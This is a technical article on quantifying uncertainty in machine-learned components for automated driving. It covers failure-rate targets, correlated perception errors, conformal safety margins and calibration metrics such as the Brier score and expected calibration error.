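*Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support* (2023) describes the same effect for road vehicles as in orbit. It assumes normally distributed positions that become less certain further into the future, and this growing uncertainty lowers the calculated collision probability at longer horizons. As a precaution, the paper uses the highest probability at any future moment as its measure of risk. However, the uncertainty grows according to a simple formula and does not come from a learned model.

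*Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024) calculates collision probabilities from the normal distributions that a learned trajectory predictor outputs for other road users. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) similarly integrates a predicted distribution for racing cars. Dilution is mathematically possible in both because collisions correspond to a bounded set of positions, but this does not show that a poorly trained predictor makes a real car look safer.

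The effect may also be weaker on the road, where the uncertainty is smaller relative to the size of the objects. With a combined radius of 2 m and a standard deviation of 3 m (invented values), an estimated direct hit gives a collision probability of 20 per cent. The standard deviation would have to exceed 14 m before that probability fell below a threshold of 1 per cent.

A lower probability can also be correct. Balch and colleagues give the example of a satellite that would certainly collide, except that its faulty thruster fires in a random direction with random strength. The more the thrust varies, the more likely the satellite is to avoid the collision. A driver who might turn into any of several lanes adds similar randomness. A predictor trained on too few junctions instead adds lack of knowledge, which can lower the calculated probability without making a collision less likely.

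## What changes when the model is used at every time step?

A satellite operator decides once per encounter whether to move, but a friction model that delivers ten values per second affects 36,000 decisions an hour. Suppose each value has a 10⁻⁵ probability of being too low, the acceptable uncertainty in the safe-distance example. An hour then contains 0.36 errors on average. The chance that it contains any error at all depends on how the errors cluster:

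| How errors occur | Chance of at least one error in an hour | Average number of errors in an hour that has any |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same hour | 36% | 1 |
| Independently | 30% | 1.2 |
| In runs of 100 values (10 s) | 0.36% | 100 |
| In whole hours when every value is wrong | 0.001% | 36,000 |

Whatever the pattern of errors, the chance of at least one wrong value in the hour can't exceed 36 per cent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The chance also can't be lower than 10⁻⁵, the probability that a given value is wrong.

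### Failures per demand and failures per hour

IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sets different targets depending on how often a machine needs a safety function. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that an emergency shutdown can be broken for months without causing harm, so the relevant measure is the probability that it fails when needed. Functions that work continuously are measured by how often they fail, because a failure can cause a hazard immediately. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives the electronic control of an aircraft's flaps and rudders as an example of a continuous function.

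Intertek (2026) lists the targets for the standard's four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest:

| Level | Failures per demand | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

If every friction value that is too low counts as a dangerous failure, an uncertainty of 10⁻⁵ per value means 0.36 failures per hour. That is 36,000 times the upper limit for level 1, even though 10⁻⁵ per value looks like level 4.

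A low friction value only leads to a collision if the leader brakes hard, so full braking can be treated as the demand. In *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) multiply the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand to get the rate of hazardous events. If the leader brakes fully once in 1,000 hours, the truck collides at most 10⁻⁸ times per hour. This holds for every row of the first table, as long as the braking is independent of the errors, because only the share of time with a wrong value matters. A false pedestrian detection, however, can make the vehicle brake suddenly without any demand, so engineers need to know how many such episodes occur per hour.

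The choice of measure can change the required level for the same equipment. Lundteigen and colleagues describe a valve that releases gas from a drum when the pressure gets too high, with a mechanical device as a second safeguard. At two demands per year, the valve is allowed to fail in 0.5 per cent of demands, which corresponds to level 2. At 20 demands per year, it is allowed to fail in only 0.05 per cent, which corresponds to level 3. The permitted number of failures per hour is about 10⁻⁶ at any demand rate, which corresponds to only level 1.

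### Brief and persistent errors

A wrong value at one time step hardly affects the gap. A follower that accelerates at 2 m/s² gets 1 cm closer in a tenth of a second. If the error persists, the follower gets 1 m closer in one second and 7 m closer in about 2.6 seconds, which is the difference between the gap for a friction of 1.1 and the gap for a friction of 0.8.

Object detection has a similar tolerance. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a vehicle approaching a stopped car. A tracker keeps tracking the car when the detector misses it, but loses it after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses the car in 10 per cent of images and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the car in 14 given images in a row is 10⁻¹⁴. If instead 80 per cent of misses are followed by another miss, the probability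 is 0.1 × 0.8¹³, or about 0.5 per cent, although the miss rate is the same.

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) studied this effect in a simulator. They replaced the perception part of Apollo, an open-source driving system, with a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. The chain switched between detecting the vehicle ahead and missing it. They varied the share of time spent in each state separately from the average time before a switch, which went up to 10 seconds. This distinguishes many short interruptions from a few long ones, which the usual accuracy measures for detectors don't do. They argue that losing an object for a long stretch may matter more than the average error over the same time.

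In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) studied false alarms using recorded traffic on German motorways. A false alarm there has to last more than a second to have noticeable consequences. At 130 km/h, one second of needless emergency braking causes a severe collision only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 m away. The researchers estimate the collision rate by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability of a situation in which such an error is dangerous. This assumes the two are independent, which may not be true in heavy rain. Their model allows separate calculations for different speeds and types of road, which remove part of the problem.

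Engineers usually test a detector on single images, so they need a way to relate errors in single images to dangerous sequences of errors. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a linking expression, a formula that bounds the probability of a sequence using the probabilities of error patterns in its images. In the paper's example, repeated errors in the position of an oncoming car lead to a wrong estimate of its speed, and the vehicle turns left in front of the car. The formula can differ between conditions, since fog may produce longer runs of errors than clear weather.

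### Combining successive images

A sequence also gives the software several chances to recognise the same object. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* tests this with its traffic-sign classifier. The researchers trained the classifier on 522 filmed approaches to a sign, then used another 392 for calibration and a further 392 for testing. They took ten successive images from each calibration and test approach. Most of the simulated disturbances, such as rain and dirt, stayed the same throughout an approach.

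The software combined the classifier's predictions by majority vote and used the most recent one to break ties. This reduced the average error rate from 7.89 to 5.57 per cent. By the tenth image it was 3.69 per cent, partly because the sign looks larger as the car gets closer.

The uncertainty of the combined answer is harder to calculate. Multiplying ten error probabilities of 7.89 per cent gives about 10⁻¹¹, far below the observed error rate of 3.69 per cent. The software could instead use the lowest or the highest uncertainty so far. The lowest tends to be too optimistic, because taking the minimum tends to select estimates that are too low. The highest is cautious, but it never falls, even when additional images make the combined answer more reliable.

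The study extends the wrapper's decision tree with four factors that describe the sequence:

- the share of earlier answers that agree with the combined one
- the number of images so far
- the number of different answers
- the sum of the certainties of the answers that agree with the combined one

The wrapper then bounds the error rate in each leaf by counting errors, as it does for single images. When the car approaches a new sign, the software clears its memory.

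The researchers compared the methods by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer). They also measured overconfidence, the part of the score caused by stated uncertainties that are too low. Lower is better for both:

| Source of the uncertainty | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single image, no vote | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
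| Latest image, with vote | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Product of all uncertainties | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest uncertainty | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Highest uncertainty | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Wrapper for sequences | 0.0356 | 0 |

The last five rows use the same combined answers, so the differences between them come only from the uncertainty estimates. Multiplying the uncertainties gives a better Brier score than taking the highest one, but the result is about 10,000 times as overconfident, which makes it a poor choice for a safety function. The wrapper for sequences did best on both measures. It reached the same score with only two of its four factors, the share of agreeing answers and the sum of certainties.

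This wrapper gives the probability that the current combined answer is wrong, not the probability that at least one answer during an hour is wrong. Groß and colleagues list the dependence between uncertainties at different time steps as an open issue for their handling rules.

### Dividing the risk among steps

A safety requirement can apply to a whole trajectory, for instance "the gap is long enough at every step with a probability of at least $1-\delta$". Engineers can meet it by giving each step $t$ a share $\delta_t$ of the accepted risk. By the union bound,

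$$P(\text{violation at some step}) \;\le\; \sum_t \delta_t \;\le\; \delta$$

If the truck accepts a risk of 10⁻⁵ per hour and divides it equally among 36,000 steps, each step gets 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. This division is valid even if the errors at different steps are not independent. With normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.04, the gap grows only from 15.0 to 16.6 m. But this small increase depends on the errors following the normal distribution far from its centre. Without that assumption, it would take about 11 billion independent error-free cases to establish such a low probability at 95 per cent confidence.

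Dividing the accepted risk equally among time steps is wasteful when only a few steps are dangerous. A vehicle that passes an obstacle in 50 steps might be close to it for only five. If the total accepted risk is 10⁻⁵, those five steps can have almost 2 × 10⁻⁶ each, which is almost ten times an equal share. The union bound is also too cautious when errors come in long runs, because a run of 100 errors counts as 100 separate violations.

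Software can also adjust the shares during the drive. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, does this for a driving policy learned by trial and error. He limits a safety cost, such as coming too close to another vehicle, rather than a probability. A limit on the expected total cost would still permit short bursts of dangerous driving. His software therefore calculates a limit for each step:

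$$\tau_t = \frac{B - C_t}{T - t}\; g_t$$

Here $B$ is the total budget, $C_t$ is the cost so far, $T-t$ is the number of remaining steps, and $g_t$ is a factor of at most 1 that decreases when traffic is dense or changing. If an action's cost would exceed $\tau_t$, the software replaces the action with a safer one.

With a budget of 10 for 100 steps and $g_t = 1$, the first limit is 0.1. If the vehicle has used 8 after 50 steps, the limit falls to 0.04. If it has used nothing after 99 steps, the last step may use all 10, so the rule allows a burst at the end.

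In four simulated driving tasks, the method reduced the average collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent. The rate fell only from 2.5 to 2.0 per cent for merging in the most strongly changed traffic. The guarantee also requires that a sufficiently safe action always exists and that the software estimates its cost correctly.

In a budget for probabilities, each step uses up its share of the risk even if nothing goes wrong. After half an hour without an error, the truck has still used half of its hourly risk. If the software changes the shares along the way, each $\delta_t$ has to bound the probability of an error given everything that has happened so far, and an average error rate from calibration data does not give that bound.

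### One margin for a whole run

Hsu and Tsukamoto avoid dividing the risk because their conformal margin $q$ covers the largest error in a whole run. The error is the difference between the predicted and true change in the machine's state $x$ (for example, its position and speed). With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error stays at or below $q$ throughout a new run.

To turn this bound into a safety guarantee, they use a barrier function $h(x)$, which is zero at the border of the safe region, positive inside it and negative outside. If $\hat f$ is the predicted rate of change of the state and $f$ the true one, the proof takes four steps:

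1. The controller uses only commands for which $\nabla h \cdot \hat f + \gamma h - \|\nabla h\|\,q \ge 0$. Here $\nabla h$ describes how $h$ changes with the state, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant.
2. The true rate of change of $h$ is $\nabla h \cdot \hat f + \nabla h \cdot (f - \hat f)$. The second term is the effect of the model's error.
3. As long as the error is at most $q$, this term can reduce the rate by at most $\|\nabla h\|\,q$. The controller has already allowed for that, so $h$ never falls faster than at the rate $\gamma h$.
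4. It follows that $h(x(t)) \ge h(x(0))\,e^{-\gamma t}$. If the machine starts in a safe state, $h$ cannot become negative, and the machine stays safe for the whole run.

The proof of stability is almost the same. It uses a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the target state and grows with distance from it. The controller chooses commands that would reduce $V$ fast enough even with an error of size $q$, so the machine approaches its target at a guaranteed rate.

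Hsu and Tsukamoto compared their controllers with versions that ignore the model's error:

| Simulated task | Length of run | Accepted error probability | Margin $q$ | Result without the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 5 s | 10% | 0.196 | Not stable at the required rate |
| Following a car | 5 s | 5% | 0.102 | Gap too short |
| Steering around an obstacle | 10 s | 10% | 0.554 | Collisions |
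| Balancing a pole on a cart | 5 s | 5% | 0.144 | Not stable at the required rate |

With the margin, the controllers met the requirement in all four tasks. In the car-following task, where the follower has to stay at least one second behind the leader, the margin adds only about 7 cm to a steady gap when $\gamma = 2$.

The guarantee covers a short run and allows a fairly high error probability. At 5 per cent per run, the error could exceed the margin in 36 of the 720 five-second runs in an hour. Not all of these runs would be unsafe, but the proof does not cover them. Limiting the risk to 10⁻⁵ per hour would require an error probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ per run and at least 72 million calibration runs.

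### When the controller changes its own inputs

Calibration data can become outdated when the weather changes or the model is used in a new place. The controller's own actions can also make it outdated. For example, if the follower's camera observes the road under the leader, that road becomes harder to see when the controller lengthens the gap.

Suppose engineers collect calibration data at a gap of 10.5 m, where the errors have a standard deviation of 0.04. They choose a margin of 0.17 for an uncertainty of 10⁻⁵, so for an estimate of 0.80 the truck keeps a gap of 15.0 m. If the standard deviation at that distance is 0.05, the true uncertainty is 3 × 10⁻⁴, more than 30 times the accepted value. Recalibrating with data from 15.0 m increases the gap to 15.9 m, where the errors are slightly larger. If the standard deviation keeps growing at the same rate with distance, the gap settles at 16.1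 m after a few recalibrations. If distance affected the errors more strongly, the truck could end up at the worst-case gap.

The method of Hsu and Tsukamoto has the same problem, because the calibration runs may come from a different controller. The margin is larger than necessary if the new controller avoids the states where the model is inaccurate, and may be too small if it reaches them more often than the calibration runs did.

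Hsu and Tsukamoto collect data under the new controller for a different purpose, because a neural network that represents $h$ or $V$ may not satisfy the controller's condition everywhere. They fix the first margin, run the controller with it, and compute a second margin for the largest violation in each run. Because the first margin no longer changes, these runs come from the controller that will be used.

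The two error probabilities add up, so if each margin has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the guarantee holds with 90 per cent probability. The guarantee is also weaker, because the machine stays near its target but may not reach it, and the lower limit for $h$ can become negative, in which case safety is no longer guaranteed.

### Adjusting the margin during operation

Another approach is to correct the margin whenever the software learns whether it was large enough. Hsu and Tsukamoto cite a method by Gibbs and Candès from 2021 that adjusts the target error rate after each case. A closely related rule adjusts the margin $m_t$ directly:

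$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the true friction was above the estimate plus the margin, and 0 otherwise. The target error rate is $\alpha$, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. With $\alpha$ = 1 per cent and $\eta$ = 0.01, an error raises the margin by 0.0099, and each value without an error lowers it by 0.0001.

Adding up the adjustments over $T$ steps gives

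$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \alpha + \frac{m_{T+1} - m_1}{\eta\,T}$$

Suppose the true friction never exceeds the estimate by more than 0.5. The margin then stops rising at about 0.51, because no errors can occur once it is above 0.5. If the margin starts at 0.09, the error rate over the first hour is at most 1.12 per cent. This bound holds for any sequence of errors, including one the controller causes, so the rule does not assume exchangeability.

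But the guarantee covers only the average over a long time. If the model suddenly starts to estimate friction 0.4 too low, the margin takes 32 errors in a row, or 3.2 seconds, to rise from 0.09 to 0.4. A follower can close 7 m in less time. A larger $\eta$ shortens the delay but makes the gap fluctuate more.

The average error rate can be correct even when the margins are useless. A rule that uses a very large margin for 99 of every 100 values and a far too small one for the remaining value has an error rate of 1 per cent, regardless of road conditions.

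When the target error rate is very low, the average takes a long time to become meaningful. With a target of 10⁻⁵ and the same $\eta$, the formula limits the error rate in the first hour to only about 0.12 per cent, or 42 errors. The limit takes about 117 hours to fall to 2 × 10⁻⁵.

The software also needs the true value after every step. A truck can measure the grip of the leader's tyres only when the leader brakes close to the limit, which is rare. If the software updates the margin only then, the guarantee applies to the average over those moments.

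### Monitors that remember

A monitor can use the history of observations to warn of danger before it occurs. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a system will violate a safety requirement within a given number of steps. They use a hidden Markov model, which describes how a system moves between states the monitor can't see and what observations each state tends to produce.

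Suppose a dirty sensor triggers a warning light in 50 per cent of time steps and a clean one in 1 per cent, independently from step to step. If one sensor in 1,000 is dirty, a single warning raises the probability that the sensor is dirty from 0.1 to 4.8 per cent. A second warning in the next step raises it to 71 per cent, if the sensor's condition doesn't change between the two steps.

If engineers know only that between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of sensors are dirty, the probability that a sensor is dirty after two warnings is between 71 and 88 per cent. Skurka and colleagues use such intervals for the initial probabilities and the probabilities of moving between states. Their monitor reports the highest risk given by any model within the intervals. If the true model lies within them, this risk is never lower than what an ideal monitor would calculate from the same observations.

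The software starts with intervals that exclude almost nothing and updates them by counting transitions in simulated runs. It then collects more runs in the areas where the estimated risk is still imprecise. With unlimited data, the intervals converge to the true probabilities if the engineers have listed the correct states. This result does not give a confidence level that intervals learned from a limited number of runs contain the true probabilities.

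Skurka and colleagues tested the monitors on simulations of an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, two robots avoiding each other, and a board game. In one of the robot tests, a monitor with single probabilities instead of intervals underestimated the risk for almost half of the observed sequences, though mostly by small amounts. In an additional test with rarely visited states, however, that monitor rated some very dangerous situations as safe, because their probabilities were estimated from only a few runs. The interval monitor almost always overestimated the risk. The main exception was a version of the board game in which the researchers withheld some of the variables that define the state.

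The interval monitor was also much more accurate than two methods that learn the risk directly from observations, although one of these was designed for systems without random behaviour. In one test it needed 20 milliseconds per estimate, fast enough for ten outputs per second. But with a larger model of 10,760 states, all the methods' estimates were far from the ideal ones, and a test with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours.

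## How can uncertainty estimates be tested?

Engineers test uncertainty estimates on many outputs with known answers, because a single wrong output cannot show whether its stated risk was correct. They check whether the stated probabilities match the observed error rates, and whether the estimates distinguish safe outputs from unsafe ones.

An estimate can have one of these properties without the other. Suppose again that a friction model errs in 0.1 per cent of dry cases and 9.1 per cent of wet ones, and that a tenth of all cases are wet:

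| Stated probability of error | Dry road | Wet road | Calibrated | Distinguishes dry from wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overall rate | 1% | 1% | yes | no |
| The true rates | 0.1% | 9.1% | yes | yes |
| A tenth of the true rates | 0.01% | 0.91% | no | yes |

If the acceptable uncertainty is 1 per cent, the truck uses the fallback value on wet roads only when it is given the true rates. Engineers can correct the estimates that are ten times too low by measuring the error rates and rescaling, but they can't correct the overall rate this way because it contains no information about the road.

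Simeone gives the overall rate as an example of a calibrated but uninformative estimate. An agent can still use it to predict its average performance correctly, since one value in 100 will be wrong.

### The Brier score

The Brier score from the traffic-sign study combines both properties in one number. With $p_i$ for the stated probability and $y_i$ for the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct output), it is

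$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. If the outputs fall into groups with the same stated probability, the score splits into three parts:

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{variability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{unreliability}}$$

Here $\bar y$ is the overall error rate, and group $k$ contains $n_k$ outputs with a stated error probability $p_k$ and an observed error rate $\bar y_k$. Variability depends only on how often the model errs. Resolution is high if the groups have very different error rates, and unreliability is low if each group's stated probability matches its observed error rate.

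Take ten outputs. Five have a stated probability of 20 per cent, and one of them is wrong. The other five have a stated probability of 40 per cent, and three of them are wrong. The squared differences add up to 0.80 in the 20 per cent group (0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) and to 1.40 in the 40 per cent group (3 × 0.6² + 2 × 0.4²), so the score is 2.20/10 = 0.22. With an overall error rate of 40 per cent, the three parts are

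$$0.24 - 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.22$$

A constant estimate of 40 per cent would be perfectly calibrated on these outputs but would score 0.24, so a miscalibrated estimate can be the better one. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) points out that measures of calibration compare a predictor only with its own calibrated version, so they don't show which of two predictors is more useful.

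If the true probability of an error is $q$ and the software states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The score is lowest when $p = q$, so it rewards stating the true probability, a property statisticians call strictly proper. But the term $q(1-q)$ makes it hard to compare scores from different tests. According to *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025), even perfect predictions score close to 0.25 when the true probabilities are near 50 per cent. When errors are rare, the score can be low even if the estimate has no skill. For example, if 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, stating that rate for every output gives a score of 0.0099.

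### Smoother estimates for pedestrian detection

*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* used the split to compare an uncertainty wrapper's decision tree with five smoother methods. The researchers simulated a car in a town under varying weather and ran the object detector YOLOv3 on images of pedestrians up to 25 m away. They calibrated the estimates on about 400,000 cases and evaluated them on about 400,000 others.

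Fuzzy and soft trees avoid sudden jumps by sending an input down several branches at once. A pedestrian at 8.76 m might count half towards one branch and half towards another, and the estimate is a weighted average of the leaves. As in the traffic-sign study, overconfidence counts only stated probabilities that are too low:

| Method | Brier score | Variability minus resolution | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
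|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.1218 | 0.1211 | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.1191 | 0.0065 | 0.1126 | 0.0592 |
| Fuzzy decision tree | 0.1357 | 0.0125 | 0.1232 | 0.0762 |
| Fuzzy random forest | 0.1380 | 0.0041 | 0.1339 | 0.0861 |
| Soft decision tree | 0.1624 | 0.00001 | 0.1624 | 0.1066 |
| Several soft trees | 0.1628 | 0.00001 | 0.1628 | 0.1075 |

All the smoother methods improved the resolution but worsened the unreliability. The random forest had a slightly better total than the decision tree, but the researchers consider it less attractive in many cases because it is overconfident.

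The split may exaggerate this difference. It groups outputs that have the same stated probability, and a smooth method can give almost every output a different one. Suppose tiny changes make all ten stated probabilities in the earlier example unique. Each group then contains a single output, with an error rate of either 0 or 100 per cent. The resolution rises from 0.04 to 0.24 and the unreliability from 0.02 to 0.22, while the Brier score stays at 0.22. The results for the soft trees have this pattern. The Brier score does not depend on the grouping, and only the random forest had a better score than the decision tree.

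The estimates in this study are also upper bounds at 99.99 per cent confidence, so they are deliberately high. The Brier score penalises this as unreliability. Overconfidence is a more useful measure for bounds because it counts only underestimates of uncertainty, which are the dangerous errors.

### Expected calibration error

To avoid groups with a single output, engineers can sort the stated probabilities into bins, such as 0 to 10 per cent and 10 to 20 per cent. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the stated and observed rates:

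$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\,\bar p_k - \bar y_k\,\big|$$

Here $\bar p_k$ is the average stated probability in bin $k$. For the ten outputs, the gaps are 0 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.10.

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose two of the five outputs at 20 per cent had been wrong, and one of the five at 40 per cent. Separate bins would give an ECE of 0.20, but a single bin from 0 to 50 per cent would give zero, because the stated and observed rates would both average 30 per cent.

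Narrow bins can make a well-calibrated estimate look miscalibrated because they hold fewer outputs. If a perfectly calibrated estimate states 10 per cent and each bin holds only ten outputs, chance alone produces an average gap of about 7 percentage points between the stated and observed rates. With 1,000 outputs per bin, the average gap falls to about 0.8 points.

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, prove that more data does not remove this noise if engineers keep narrowing the bins so that each holds only a few outputs. They also tested an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes. As the number of bins changed, the calibration error stayed fairly stable for all pictures together but varied enormously for single classes of 1,300 pictures each. They warn that analysts can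 choose bins that give the result they want, which is a problem if regulators rely on the measure.

### Tests without bins

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend cumulative differences instead. Engineers sort the outputs by stated probability and calculate

$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-p_j)$$

for every $k$. If the estimate is well calibrated, the curve stays close to zero. Its slope shows where the stated probabilities are wrong. For the original ten outputs, the curve is at 0 after the five at 20 per cent and at 0.1 after all ten. It rises by 0.1 over half of the outputs, so the stated probabilities there are too low by 0.2 on average.

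The distance between the highest and lowest points of the curve summarises the miscalibration without the need to choose bins. For the full ImageNet data, this distance was 0.033, about 112 times the standard deviation expected from chance, so the miscalibration was certain but modest. The curve also showed that the classifier was well calibrated for the third of pictures whose stated probabilities were at least 97 per cent.

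These measures can still jump when the stated risks barely change. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example, restated here for a model with two equally common inputs, one it always gets wrong and one it always gets right. Stating a 50 per cent risk of error for both is perfectly calibrated. If the software instead states 50.1 per cent for the wrong output and 49.9 per cent for the right one, the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499 and the cumulative measure jumps to about 0.25. With three equal bins, both values fall into the middle one and the ECE is zero again.

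The smooth calibration error avoids such jumps. It multiplies each difference between outcome and stated probability by a weight that can change only gradually with the stated probability. The error is the largest average weighted difference that any such weights can produce, about 0.0005 in the example. The drawback is that this measure treats stated probabilities of 49.9 and 50.1 per cent almost alike, while a controller with a threshold of 50 per cent acts differently on them. Gopalan and Hu conclude that no existing measure is at once useful for decisions, easy to estimate, stable under small changes and applicable beyond yes-or-no outcomes.

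### When the dangerous cases are rare

An uncertainty estimate can have a good average score even if it fails in the cases that matter most. Stating 10⁻⁵ when the true probability is 10⁻² adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, less than the 0.0004 added by stating 12 per cent when the true probability is 10 per cent. Yet the first error is far more serious for a controller with a strict threshold.

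Suppose a friction value is too low with a probability of 10⁻⁵ when the sensor is clean and 10⁻² when it is dirty, and the sensor is dirty in one case out of 1,000. About half of all errors then happen with a dirty sensor. The table compares an estimate that always states 10⁻⁵ with one that states the correct probabilities:

| Expected result | Always 10⁻⁵ | Correct probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, one bin per stated value | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
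| Brier score | 1.999 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.989 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Logarithmic score | 2.40 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.81 × 10⁻⁴ |

An ECE of 10⁻⁵ looks excellent, and the Brier scores differ by only 0.5 per cent. The logarithmic score is the average of $-\ln p$ for errors and $-\ln(1-p)$ for correct outputs. It depends on the ratio between probabilities, so it is a third higher for the estimate that does not account for the dirty sensor.

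Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues for replacing the Brier score with the likelihood, whose logarithm gives the logarithmic score. If an event has a probability of one in ten, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of one in four. Jewson considers this clearly wrong, since the zero forecast rules out something that happens regularly. The logarithmic score gives the zero forecast an infinite penalty if the event occurs.

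Under the Brier score, the correct forecast of one in ten would still beat both. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) proves that this also holds for rare events. But engineers usually have to choose between estimates that are all somewhat wrong, so the size of the penalty matters. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes a version of a proper score strictly for rare events, with an adjustable weighting that controls how strongly the scale of the probabilities affects the total.

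No score can make up for missing data. In 100,000 test cases, there is a 37 per cent chance that no error happens with a dirty sensor. If none does, the estimate that is always 10⁻⁵ scores better on all three measures.

### Decision calibration

A controller needs correct probabilities only where they affect what it does. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, turn this into a definition. For a loss function $\ell$ and a decision rule $\delta$ that picks an action from the stated probabilities $\hat p$, they require

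$$\mathbb{E}[\,\ell(\hat Y,\delta(\hat p))\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,\ell(Y,\delta(\hat p))\,]$$

The outcomes $\hat Y$ on the left side of the equation follow the stated probabilities, while $Y$ on the right is the actual outcome. An estimate is decision calibrated for a set of loss functions if the equation holds for every pairing of a loss in the set with a rule that is optimal for some loss in the set.

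Suppose the truck uses the fallback value whenever the stated probability of error is above 30 per cent, and using the fallback incurs a fixed loss. Of the original ten outputs, the truck accepts the five at 20 per cent. The expected number of errors among these five is one, and one occurs. The 40 per cent stated for the other five is too low, but this doesn't change the loss, because the truck replaces those outputs anyway. The estimate is therefore decision calibrated for this single decision, although it is not calibrated.

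If using the fallback is half as bad as an error, the threshold rises to 50 per cent and the truck accepts all ten outputs. The estimates imply three errors, but four occur. Replacing the five outputs at 40 per cent would have been better, because three of them were wrong and using the fallback five times is only as bad as 2.5 errors.

Decision calibration also needs less data than full calibration when there are many possible labels. Full calibration requires checking every combination of stated probabilities, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of labels. A decision between a few actions divides these combinations into a few regions, and the stated probabilities have to be right on average in each region. Zhao and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed for this grows only polynomially with the number of actions and labels. Their algorithm finds the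 division with the largest gaps between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, corrects the probabilities and repeats.

One test of the correction used images of seven types of skin lesion. In an example where a hospital decides whether to treat a patient, the true loss was generally much higher than the loss calculated from the model's probabilities. After the correction, the two almost matched, but the decisions improved only slightly. The benefits were smaller on ImageNet with 1,000 classes.

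The usual check of a classifier's highest probability is enough for the special case in which a system either reports a label or answers "I don't know", and all wrong labels are equally bad. It is not enough for a vehicle, because mistaking a pedestrian for a plastic bag is worse than the opposite mistake.

An estimate that always equals the overall rate passes the test for decision calibration, so Zhao and colleagues also require that their correction not increase the squared error. The equation holds only on average over all cases, so the expected loss can still be wrong for a subset of them, such as rainy nights.

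### The expected cost of accepting or rejecting

*ECUASₙ* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) scores the model's output and its uncertainty together. If the stated uncertainty $u$ is at most $\gamma$, the system accepts the output, and the penalty is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. Otherwise the system rejects the output, and the penalty is $\gamma$. For the truck, rejecting the output means using the fallback value.

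In the dirty-sensor example, with a fallback cost of 10⁻⁴, the constant estimate of 10⁻⁵ has an expected cost of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ per friction value. Using the correct probabilities halves this to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, because the truck then rejects the values from the dirty sensor. The Brier scores of the two estimates differed by only 0.5 per cent.

If engineers don't know the rejection cost, they can average over all possible costs, with a parameter $n$ that sets the weights. When the number of possible answers is very large, two versions have simple formulas:

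$$n=1:\;\; (u-y)^2 + y \qquad\qquad n=0:\;\; u - y\ln u$$

With $n=1$, all rejection costs get equal weight, and the average is the Brier score plus the error rate. Costs between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ carry only 0.009 per cent of the weight, so the score barely reflects performance for a truck with a threshold in that range. With $n=0$, each tenfold range of costs gets the same weight, and the penalty for a confident error can be unlimited. Estienne and colleagues recommend this version when accepting a wrong output would have severe consequences.

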